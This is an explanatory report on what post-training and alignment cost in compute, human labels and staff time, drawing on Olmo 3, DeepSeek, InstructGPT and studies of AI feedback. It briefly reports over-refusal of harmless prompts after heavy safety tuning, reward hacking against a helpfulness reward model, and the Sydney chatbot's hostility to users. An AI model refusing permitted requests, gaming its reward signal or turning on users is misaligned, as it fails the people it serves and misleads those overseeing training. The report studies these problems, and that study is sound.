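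Think needed so much generation because its rollouts were long, averaging more than 10,000 tokens and reaching up to 32,768, and its training ran for more steps. In all, the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct, a 33-fold difference.

These figures can also be used to check the compute formulas. Think's RLVR took about 5 GPU-hours per million training tokens, while its pre-training took 0.19. The ratio is about 27, although by the formulas reinforcement learning in a set-up like this one needs at most about twice the FLOP per token (12N against 6N). Most of the difference probably comes from slow generation, idle trainers, and rollouts that were generated but never used for training. Instruct's RLVR was even less efficient, at about 10 GPU-hours per million tokens, and took fewer GPU-hours in total than Think's only because it trained on far fewer tokens.

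The 17-fold gap does not hold for all reasoning models. At 7 billion parameters, post-training took 10,046 GPU-hours for Think and 4,169 for Instruct, and Think used less than twice as much energy as Instruct.

The gap also depends on counting SFT on reasoning examples as part of the shared base. Instruct went through this stage because it improved the model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. If the stage counts as post-training for each version, the totals rise to about 123,000 kWh for Think and 31,000 kWh for Instruct, and the gap shrinks from 17-fold to fourfold. The 17-fold gap is more relevant to a developer who already has the shared model, and the fourfold gap to one who starts from a plain base model.

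### How long the runs took

Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took roughly 56 days. About 47 of those went to the base model, including mid-training and the long-document stage. The nine days of post-training were 16 per cent of the calendar time, a larger share than post-training's share of the GPU-hours.

The team spent much of that time choosing settings and checking results. For SFT, they tried four learning rates (which control how far each update moves the model) at the same time, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. Extra GPUs would not have shortened this stage proportionally, because a few very long answers can delay a whole batch.

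After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Morrison and colleagues count 95,900 GPU-hours for Think's RLVR, which is about 18 days on 224 GPUs, so their figure probably includes at least some of the extension.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on when the developer stops. If the first five days also ran on 224 GPUs, they would have used about 27,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 per cent of pre-training. With the extension, the total would be about 140,000, or 13 per cent.

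### The rise of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so the two differ only in their post-training. R1 and its precursor, R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000. That is nearly 30 times as many hours as V3's post-training. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without SFT first, took 101,000 of those hours, running for about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. R1 itself took 41,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 hours on the same machines, and preparing its SFT data took another 5,000. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier tests of the approach on a 30-billion-parameter model.

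Reinforcement learning probably took most of R1's 41,000 GPU-hours too. The main SFT set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and the model went through it two or three times. At the speed of V3's pre-training, this training would take between 1,600 and 2,300 GPU-hours.

The results were much cheaper to copy than to produce. DeepSeek used the same 805,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning that model took between 3.6 and 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP by the 6N rule. One H100 running at the Olmo team's pre-training speed would need 250 to 370 hours, at a cost of $500 to $750.

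By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending even more on post-training. It put the budget for V3.2 at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training, and argued that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. If "pre-training" means the original V3 run, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000. But V3.2 also had about 946 billion tokens of continued pre-training, mostly to adapt it to a new form of attention, and DeepSeek didn't make clear whether the pre-training cost includes that.

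The training process had also become more complex. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and online search. It then used these models to generate training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. For agent tasks, DeepSeek created more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts. If the 10 per cent figure excludes the cost of training the specialists, the full cost was higher.

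Two companies have claimed still higher ratios, but neither gave FLOP, GPU-hours or the length of the run in its announcement. When xAI announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. When Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced its programming model Composer 1.5 in February 2026, it said that post-training had used more compute than the pre-training of the underlying model. Such ratios also depend on the size of the base model, since a company that starts from a small model can pass 100 per cent with much less compute than one that starts from a very large model.

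SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimates that post-training takes a much lower share of compute at some other developers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) estimates that Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, uses around 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the firm thinks the figure was probably under 5 per cent at launch. It believes Google used more for Gemini 3, though still little compared with its rivals.

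Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of its progress therefore came from post-training. If they are right, a figure for post-training's share of the cost of any one of those models would be misleading. OpenAI would have paid for pre-training once and for post-training several times, and each new model would have built on what the company learned from the last.

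The growth is clearest in models that reason at length or act as agents. Olmo 3 Instruct came out nearly four years after InstructGPT, but its own post-training took a smaller share of compute than InstructGPT's did.

### How much of the growth is alignment training

None of these developers gives a separate figure for safety training. DeepSeek would find it difficult to provide one for V3.2, because it merged reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into a single reinforcement learning stage. It did so because a model trained in successive stages tends to forget what it learned earlier. In the merged stage, rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, and another model scores general tasks against criteria specific to each prompt. DeepSeek could still publish the number of tokens used for each kind of task, which would allow a rough division of the cost.

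DeepSeek trained a second version of the model, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone, which shows that the alignment part is optional. Even if DeepSeek had published the cost of both versions, the difference would not isolate the cost of alignment, because the company also encouraged Speciale to write longer answers.

The reported figures for R1 set an upper limit on the compute used for alignment training. R1-Zero was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its 101,000 GPU hours count as ability training. That leaves 46,000 hours, or 31 per cent of the total, and alignment probably took much less than that. In the main supervised fine-tuning set, the general category, which covers creative writing, role-play, open questions and similar tasks, made up 22 per cent of the examples but only 6 per cent of the tokens, because the answers were short. Mathematics and code made up most of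 the rest. The set had no category for safety or refusals.

Some alignment training adds almost nothing to the cost of a training run. R1 tended to mix languages while reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one. The model had to generate the answers anyway, so the extra compute was negligible. When DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

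Reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward signal, also gives developers a reason to run preference-based reinforcement learning for less time than RLVR. When DeepSeek trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell, because the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. A program that checks arithmetic is harder to exploit, so developers can usually continue RLVR for longer.

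DPO took 661 GPU-hours for Olmo Think and 775 for Olmo Instruct, or 0.06 and 0.07 per cent of pre-training. Instruct's DPO and its own SFT together took 1,422 GPU-hours (0.14 per cent of pre-training), which would cost about $2,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. Counting all of Instruct's post-training as alignment, including its RLVR and the reasoning SFT it shares with Think, would raise the share to only 2.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for InstructGPT.

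Think's alignment share is harder to estimate, because 99 per cent of its separate post-training was RLVR. Most of that was probably ability training, but the prompts included general conversation and instruction-following as well as mathematics and code. The hours are not broken down by purpose. If, for illustration, a quarter of them went on training behaviour, alignment would equal about 2.3 per cent of pre-training.

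Most of the growth in post-training since 2022 seems to have come from ability training. For models whose training is documented in detail, alignment training probably used between 0.1 and 2.5 per cent as much compute as pre-training, with no clear upward trend. This range may not hold for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which could be spending considerably more on the safety of their current models. The cost of compute is unlikely to keep a developer like the Olmo team from doing more alignment training. If the team had spent ten times as much on Instruct's SFT and DPO runs, they would still have cost less than $30,000, or about 1.4 per cent of the cost of pre-training.

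## Labels, experiments and staff time

The final runs used only a small part of the compute behind Olmo 3's preference training. Morrison and colleagues logged GPU-hours for the whole project, covering both model sizes and all versions, and separated the final runs from development compute.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
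| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | 40 |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | 14 |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning, generation | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | 11 |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

The project's four final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours, and the experiments before them took 65,322, more than 30 times as many. At $2 an hour, counting the experiments raises the cost of DPO from about $3,900 to $134,500. DPO's share also rises, but only from 0.13 per cent of the final runs to 0.8 per cent of the whole project, which would have cost $16.7 million at the same price. The share rises because pre-training needed fewer experiments in proportion to its size. Few teams can afford to repeat a full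 pre-training run, but they can try dozens of versions of a DPO run that takes a few hundred GPU-hours.

Post-training's overall share grows much more, from 9 per cent of the GPU-hours in the final runs to 21 per cent of the project's, with reinforcement learning alone taking 17 per cent. Most of that was probably ability training. If a quarter of the SFT and reinforcement learning hours went on shaping behaviour, alignment training, including DPO, would account for about 6 per cent of the project, compared with 2.4 per cent of the final runs.

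In an earlier audit of smaller models, Morrison and a different group of co-authors put development at about half of all compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages. A project that only pre-trains a model goes through one main round of choosing data and settings, whereas Olmo 3 went through at least six.

The table leaves out the team's 4.9 million AMD GPU-hours of data generation, but emissions allow a rough comparison. Data generation produced 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs together. The audit doesn't divide this total between generating data for DPO, generating data for SFT, and finding RLVR prompts that were too easy for the model. Even if all of it had been for DPO, DPO and its data would have produced less than a fifth of the project's computing emissions.

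### Research compute at three companies

No commercial developer has published a breakdown this detailed, but the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those totals with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. They shifted the release dates by one quarter because companies pay for training before release. Final runs made up 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put the share at 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion.

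The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from their own documents, but the costs of the final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu took each model's FLOP count, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars using assumed utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result varied.

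Denain and Wu say the error bars for all three companies are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. They call this a lower bound because the total still includes the company's spending on Hailuo experiments.

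The OpenAI figure is even less certain. According to Epoch AI, the spending total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion. For GPT-4.5, which was probably the most expensive model in the estimate, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The resulting cost ranges from about $130 million with every low value to about $1.2 billion with every high value.

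None of these estimates can show how much the companies spent on alignment. Denain and Wu count pre-training and post-training together as the final run. The rest of the spending covers experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, and some of it went on video models. Outsiders mostly have to guess even the split between pre-training and post-training. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the base model's compute. The 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending outside final runs could therefore include a great deal of safety research or very little.

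The estimates also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

### What people are paid for

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI used a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers.

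A later estimate of label prices gives a rough idea of what the work might have cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) price each preference comparison by a person at $1.30, based on a 2022 study at Anthropic. In that study, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to draw harmful answers from a model, and collected 39,000 to 45,000 samples, depending on which version of the data one counts.

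One comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would have cost about $43,000 at $1.30 per comparison. The contractors also wrote about 13,000 answers, which takes longer than comparing them. Repeating InstructGPT's two training runs on H100s at the Olmo team's pre-training speed would cost about $7,700. OpenAI must have paid more for compute in 2022, when chips were slower, but labels could still have been the larger expense. Meta collected more than one million comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023. At the same price, those comparisons would have cost at least $1.3 million.

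Paying people to train models has since become a large business. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to teach and test AI models. By February 2026 it had more than 30,000 contractors and was paying them over $1.5 million a day, according to a Business Insider report cited in Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, and 91 per cent came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Contractors receive about two-thirds of the revenue, which is roughly $2.3 million a day for those six months.

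Whether data now costs more than compute depends on what counts as compute. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They compare the revenues of several labelling companies with the cost of compute for the final training runs of six models. The revenues include work for every customer, and the compute figure leaves out all experiments. Scale AI's revenue that year was about $870 million, nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on final training runs but about a sixth of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

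Zhu and Kang also look at two models individually, assuming that each training example costs $100. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at that price. MiniMax-M1 needed about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples, which would cost $14 million, though MiniMax did not report what it spent on labels. Both models were learning skills such as reasoning and programming, so they provide little evidence about the price of alignment data.

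Based on more recent figures, compute appears to be the larger cost for the biggest developers. The blogger willdepue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year with data vendors, but gives no method. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, testified (Quartz, 2026). That figure probably includes the cost of serving customers, so it covers much more than research compute. The $7 billion is spread across many developers and excludes data they produce themselves.

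Most of this money probably goes toward making models more capable. Mercor's contractors, for example, work on legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code. None of the totals separates spending on that work from spending on teaching a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. Labels look expensive next to pre-training data partly because developers pay for so little of that data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) examines 64 models and argues that paying the people who wrote their training text should be the largest cost of building them.

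### Replacing people with AI feedback

Developers can reduce the cost of labels by having a language model compare answers. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt. A second model reads both, along with instructions about what makes an answer good, and picks one. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices or uses them as preference pairs for DPO. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, in which the second model follows a written list of principles.

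Several papers have compared the cost of labels from models with that of human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared GPT-4's prices with Google Cloud's rate for human annotation. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes a method in which people label 15 per cent of the examples and a reward model labels the rest. Banerjee and colleagues used two small open-weight models, one to write the conversations and the other to judge them.

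| Source of labels | Cost per example | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| People, Google Cloud rate | $0.67 | Reading about 304 words |
| People, 2022 crowdworker pay | $1.30 | Labour only |
| GPT-4, 2023 prices | $0.06 | Two judgements, with the answers in opposite orders |
| 15% people, 85% reward model | $0.10 | Human labels and computing |
| Open-weight models, 2026 prices | $0.010–$0.019 | Writing the example and 32 judgements |

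Both GPT-4 and the open-weight judge saw the answers in different orders, because judges tend to favour an answer based on where it appears. Each GPT-4 judgement cost about 3 cents in 2023, while each judgement of the helpfulness data in the 2026 experiment cost about 0.03 cents. The price therefore fell to about a hundredth in three years, although the judges and tasks differed. With the mixed method, people still account for nearly all the cost. The estimates in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* leave out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the AI judge. In a blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) compares Llama 2's human labels with a later synthetic method and claims a similar elevenfold saving.

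*RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that AI feedback gave results comparable to human feedback on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Banerjee and colleagues also took price into account, asking what a developer gets for the same amount of money. They used SFT and then DPO to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers or write summaries. A judge model then compared each answer with a reference answer. For the helpfulness task, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

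Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. Adding more usually did little, and sometimes made the model worse. After training on $1,000 of synthetic data, Olmo 3 7B's win rate against the reference answer on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

The best human data improved helpfulness slowly, but the gains continued as the budget grew. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, it remained behind synthetic data for all three models. Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally worked less well than spending it all on the better kind.

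Banerjee and colleagues suggest that synthetic data stopped helping because one 8-billion-parameter model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all. Additional examples would then add less and less new information. A stronger generator might raise the limit.

Human data can also be poor. One dataset used Reddit votes as a measure of preference, and training on it left all three models less helpful than before. Comments get votes for being funny or easy to see as well as for giving useful advice, and they don't read much like an assistant's answers. After cleaning, the dataset still gave worse results than the best human dataset.

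These results are less informative about safety, because the 2026 experiment did not test refusals or honesty. The final judge was also a language model, so its choices might favour text written in the style of other language models. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, its choices matched those of two of the paper's authors 72 and 76 per cent of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. This suggests that the judge can detect obvious differences in quality, but 50 examples are too few to reveal rarer errors. In safety training, if the judge overlooks a rare but serious kind of harm, the new model could learn to overlook it too.

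### How few examples are enough

A developer can also save money by collecting less data and choosing it carefully. LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples and reported strong performance. Other researchers at the time were more sceptical about how well cheaply fine-tuned models could compete with the best commercial ones.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a similarly small dataset could make a model safer. They started with 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. They took the requests from the Anthropic red-teaming data that had cost at least $60,000 to collect. GPT-3.5 rewrote the requests as instructions and answered them, mostly with refusals, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

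After training on the general instructions alone, the model answered 50 malicious instructions, and the researchers read the answers and judged 44 unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples substantially reduced harmfulness, and even 100 had some effect. Performance on three standard benchmarks barely changed. On one of them, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2 per cent without safety data and 77.1 per cent with 2,000 safety examples. Safety results were similar for two other models.

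Too much safety data made the models refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples, the main model wrongly treated more than half of 50 safe test prompts as dangerous. These prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", contained words that also appear in harmful requests. The model seems to have learned to refuse partly because of certain words rather than harmful intent. The 50 prompts came from an early version of a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, which other developers could use to check for the same problem.

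The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. Training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" was less effective against requests phrased as commands. The models could also reject a harmful opinion when asked about it directly and then write a defence of it when instructed to. Bianchi and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to bypass the training, and they expected that expert attackers would succeed. A small dataset can therefore make a model refuse many obvious requests, but the study does not show that it makes the model secure.

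Later results for human data show that training on a small dataset can also make a model worse. In the 2026 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B was already fairly good at writing summaries before any further training, and its summaries beat the reference 41 per cent of the time. After training on 230 human-labelled examples, they did so only 20 per cent of the time. The model needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover its original score. The researchers suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill before there is enough data to improve it. Llama and Olmo could barely do the task beforehand, so they had no such skill to damage.

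The difference between the two studies may come from what the models had to learn. Bianchi and colleagues wanted the model to recognise and decline certain requests, which is a fairly simple change. Writing better summaries requires many small judgements about what to include. Small datasets are more likely to be enough for the simpler kind of change. Some alignment goals, such as being honest about uncertainty, are probably more like summarising.

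### Staff and safety testing

Staff time is the hardest cost to estimate, because companies rarely say how many people work on alignment. Author lists roughly show the size of whole projects. The Olmo 3 report has 67 authors and Meta's paper on Llama 3 has several hundred, but most of them probably didn't work on alignment. OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times figures summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). That total covers all of its research and development, including alignment.

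Pay at the leading companies has risen quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI set aside about $20 billion in extra stock compensation through 2030 to compete for researchers and engineers. The compensation is for staff generally, but it also makes alignment research more expensive, because people who can improve a model's behaviour can often improve its abilities too.

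Staff time can easily cost more than the compute for preference training. If five people spent six months on it and each cost their employer $300,000 a year, their time would cost $750,000, more than five times the $134,500 of compute that the Olmo project used for DPO and its experiments. The number of staff and the annual cost per person are only assumptions, but staff time would still cost more than the compute if both were halved.

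Safety testing adds more work. In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find and fix its weaknesses. The $60,000 for Anthropic's 2022 exercise covered the crowdworkers but not the researchers who planned the study and analysed the results. The developer can reuse examples from red-teaming to train later models, as Bianchi and colleagues did, but each new model may fail in different ways and needs its own tests. Testing will therefore probably remain a recurring cost even if training data becomes almost free.

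AI systems may take over some of the researchers' work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If such systems prove reliable, developers could try many more fixes without hiring more people. Morrison and colleagues warn that using language models to search for better training methods could further increase development compute. Using more compute to save staff time could still be worthwhile for alignment, because individual experiments can be cheap. For example, each final DPO run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models would cost about $1,300 to $1,550 at $2 per GPU-hour. People would still need to decide which behaviour counts as a failure and check that a fix works outside the experiment.

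### Inventing a method and repeating it

A developer that follows the published Olmo 3 method can skip most of the experiments behind it and may be able to reuse the data, but still has to test the result.

Developers can learn even from competitors that don't publish their methods. Denain and Wu mention rumours, studies of how a rival's model behaves, and training on its outputs. They cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. If copying saves a company many experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of its compute spending. MiniMax's figures fit this pattern but Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

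Training a model on another model's outputs can transfer safety behavior as well as ability. Bianchi and colleagues point to Vicuna, an open-weight model whose developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna learned to refuse some harmful requests, including a question about how to kill someone, even though its training data wasn't built to teach safety. Its developers benefited from safety work that OpenAI had paid for.

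A method reused on another model may still need adjustment. Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples worked similarly on three models, but Banerjee and colleagues' small sets of human-labelled summaries harmed Qwen while barely affecting Llama and Olmo. A careful developer would therefore run its own experiments before relying on someone else's data. For simple refusals like those Bianchi and colleagues taught, these experiments need not be expensive. They trained each model on two workstation GPUs, and 500 new examples would cost about $650 at the 2022 crowdworker rate.

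## How the cost of alignment affects what developers do

The alignment tax is everything a developer gives up to align a model, including money, time and performance. The compute for alignment training is only part of it. The EA Forum's entry on the term credits Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, with distinguishing two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, for example by persuading them individually. The other is to reduce it, which is the aim of research on cheaper methods.

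### Why a low tax should help

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* argues for a low alignment tax because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." RLHF at first made OpenAI's model worse at some tasks, which gave customers who needed those skills a reason to keep using the unaligned GPT-3. The larger concern was that future, highly capable systems might stay unaligned for the same reason.

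OpenAI still called RLHF a low-tax technique, because adding pre-training text had mostly solved the problem. But even with the added text, the model trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests, and OpenAI warned that the text could make some undesirable behaviour more likely if it contained that behaviour.

Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that if several companies have equally good base models and one loses performance through alignment, its customers can move to a rival. Switching is easy for businesses that use a model through an API (a connection from their own software), so Leike thinks even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He concedes that the products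 also differed in other ways.

Leike points out that even a company with no rivals would lose money by selling a weaker model, paying for extra development or releasing later.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026, and that its explanation referred to one developer pausing to put safety measures in place. A pause is among the most expensive safety measures a company can take, especially alone, so the withdrawal fits the argument that cost affects what developers do.

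### Money, delay and lost performance

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates cost, date and performance when comparing safe AI systems with their rivals. Leike divides the alignment tax in much the same way.

The cost of alignment includes researchers' time, human feedback and software as well as compute. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. That is well above the 1.8 per cent for the compute of its two published training runs, although the two figures are percentages of different totals. He adds that most of the cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so its share should shrink as models grow, unless developers choose to put more effort into aligning larger models.

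RLHF causes delay because developers do its steps in sequence, and each step may need debugging. Leike says the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three months because OpenAI could reuse data and code. He doesn't expect the speedup to last, because developers will need new methods once people struggle to judge a model's work.

Lost performance is the easiest form to define. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

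Δ<sub>tax</sub> = Φ(θ<sub>pre</sub>; D) − Φ(θ<sub>safe</sub>; D)

θ<sub>pre</sub> and θ<sub>safe</sub> are the model's parameters before and after safety training, D is a set of tests of general ability, and Φ is the model's score on them. A positive result means that the model got worse.

The researchers trained two small open-weight models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO. They also tried a correction that uses a small sample of general data to estimate which parameter changes would affect general ability, then removes those changes from each safety update. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5 7B, where higher is better.

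| Test | Before | SFT then DPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Coping with altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

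If Φ is the average of the six general tests (the four in the table and two others), the correction reduced the tax from 5.1 points to 1.9. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tax fell from 6.3 points to 1.4, but the correction also slightly lowered its score on harmful requests. The loss varied widely between tests, so a customer who needs precise instruction-following would lose 12 points with the uncorrected Qwen model, while one who needs general knowledge would barely notice a difference.

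These results measure the tax on additional safety training, because both models had already been through a developer's post-training. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from the base model, which would probably have been much worse at following instructions. In the SFT comparison, the correction raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data, the older remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce the performance tax by spending more on compute, which is a good trade when compute is cheap.

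Leike suggests converting lost performance into money by measuring how much extra compute the aligned model needs at inference time to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the alignment tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40 per cent. By his own definition it should be 30 per cent, because the unaligned model would also write one answer for each of those tasks.

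The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, since a base model doesn't try to help. *The case for a negative alignment tax* questions the common view that zero tax is the best possible outcome. Leike notes, however, that the customers' preference doesn't account for content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. Developers have a commercial reason to teach a model to follow instructions but may have much less reason to teach it to refuse.

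### Whether RLHF sped up AI development

Alignment training that makes a model more useful also makes it more profitable, and the profits can pay for developing a more dangerous model. On this view, cheap alignment training could leave less time to solve the harder safety problems.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) rejects this objection to his own work. He argues that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, that imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

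He also doubts that delay would have helped much, because if companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more abruptly. He expects most useful safety research to happen when systems are close enough to being dangerous for researchers to study the failures directly. He also thinks researchers needed a working version of the basic method before they could test more ambitious ones, such as having AI systems help people judge answers.

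ChatGPT had just become a success when Christiano published this, and a critic in the comments thought that success refuted him. The critic attributed most of it to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also said that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by then, except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. That would make it less likely that someone else would soon have done the same.

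Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a convenient chatbot that anyone could try, released before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a similar effect. Their disagreement narrowed once the critic explained that total AI investment might be $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2 to 5 per cent. He estimated that its release had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

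Soon afterwards the critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as new evidence. Sydney was often hostile to users, and the critic called it economically unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

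Another comment on Sydney suggested that RLHF may be only slightly better than SFT at producing good answers but considerably better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. If so, the arguments for and against cheap alignment depend on the same effect, because training that stops a chatbot from threatening customers both makes it safer and lets the company sell it.

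Later events support part of Christiano's case. Meta and other developers soon adopted preference training, so OpenAI was clearly not the only developer able to do it. But they did so after ChatGPT had shown the value of such training, so it is unclear from their choices when they would have adopted it otherwise.

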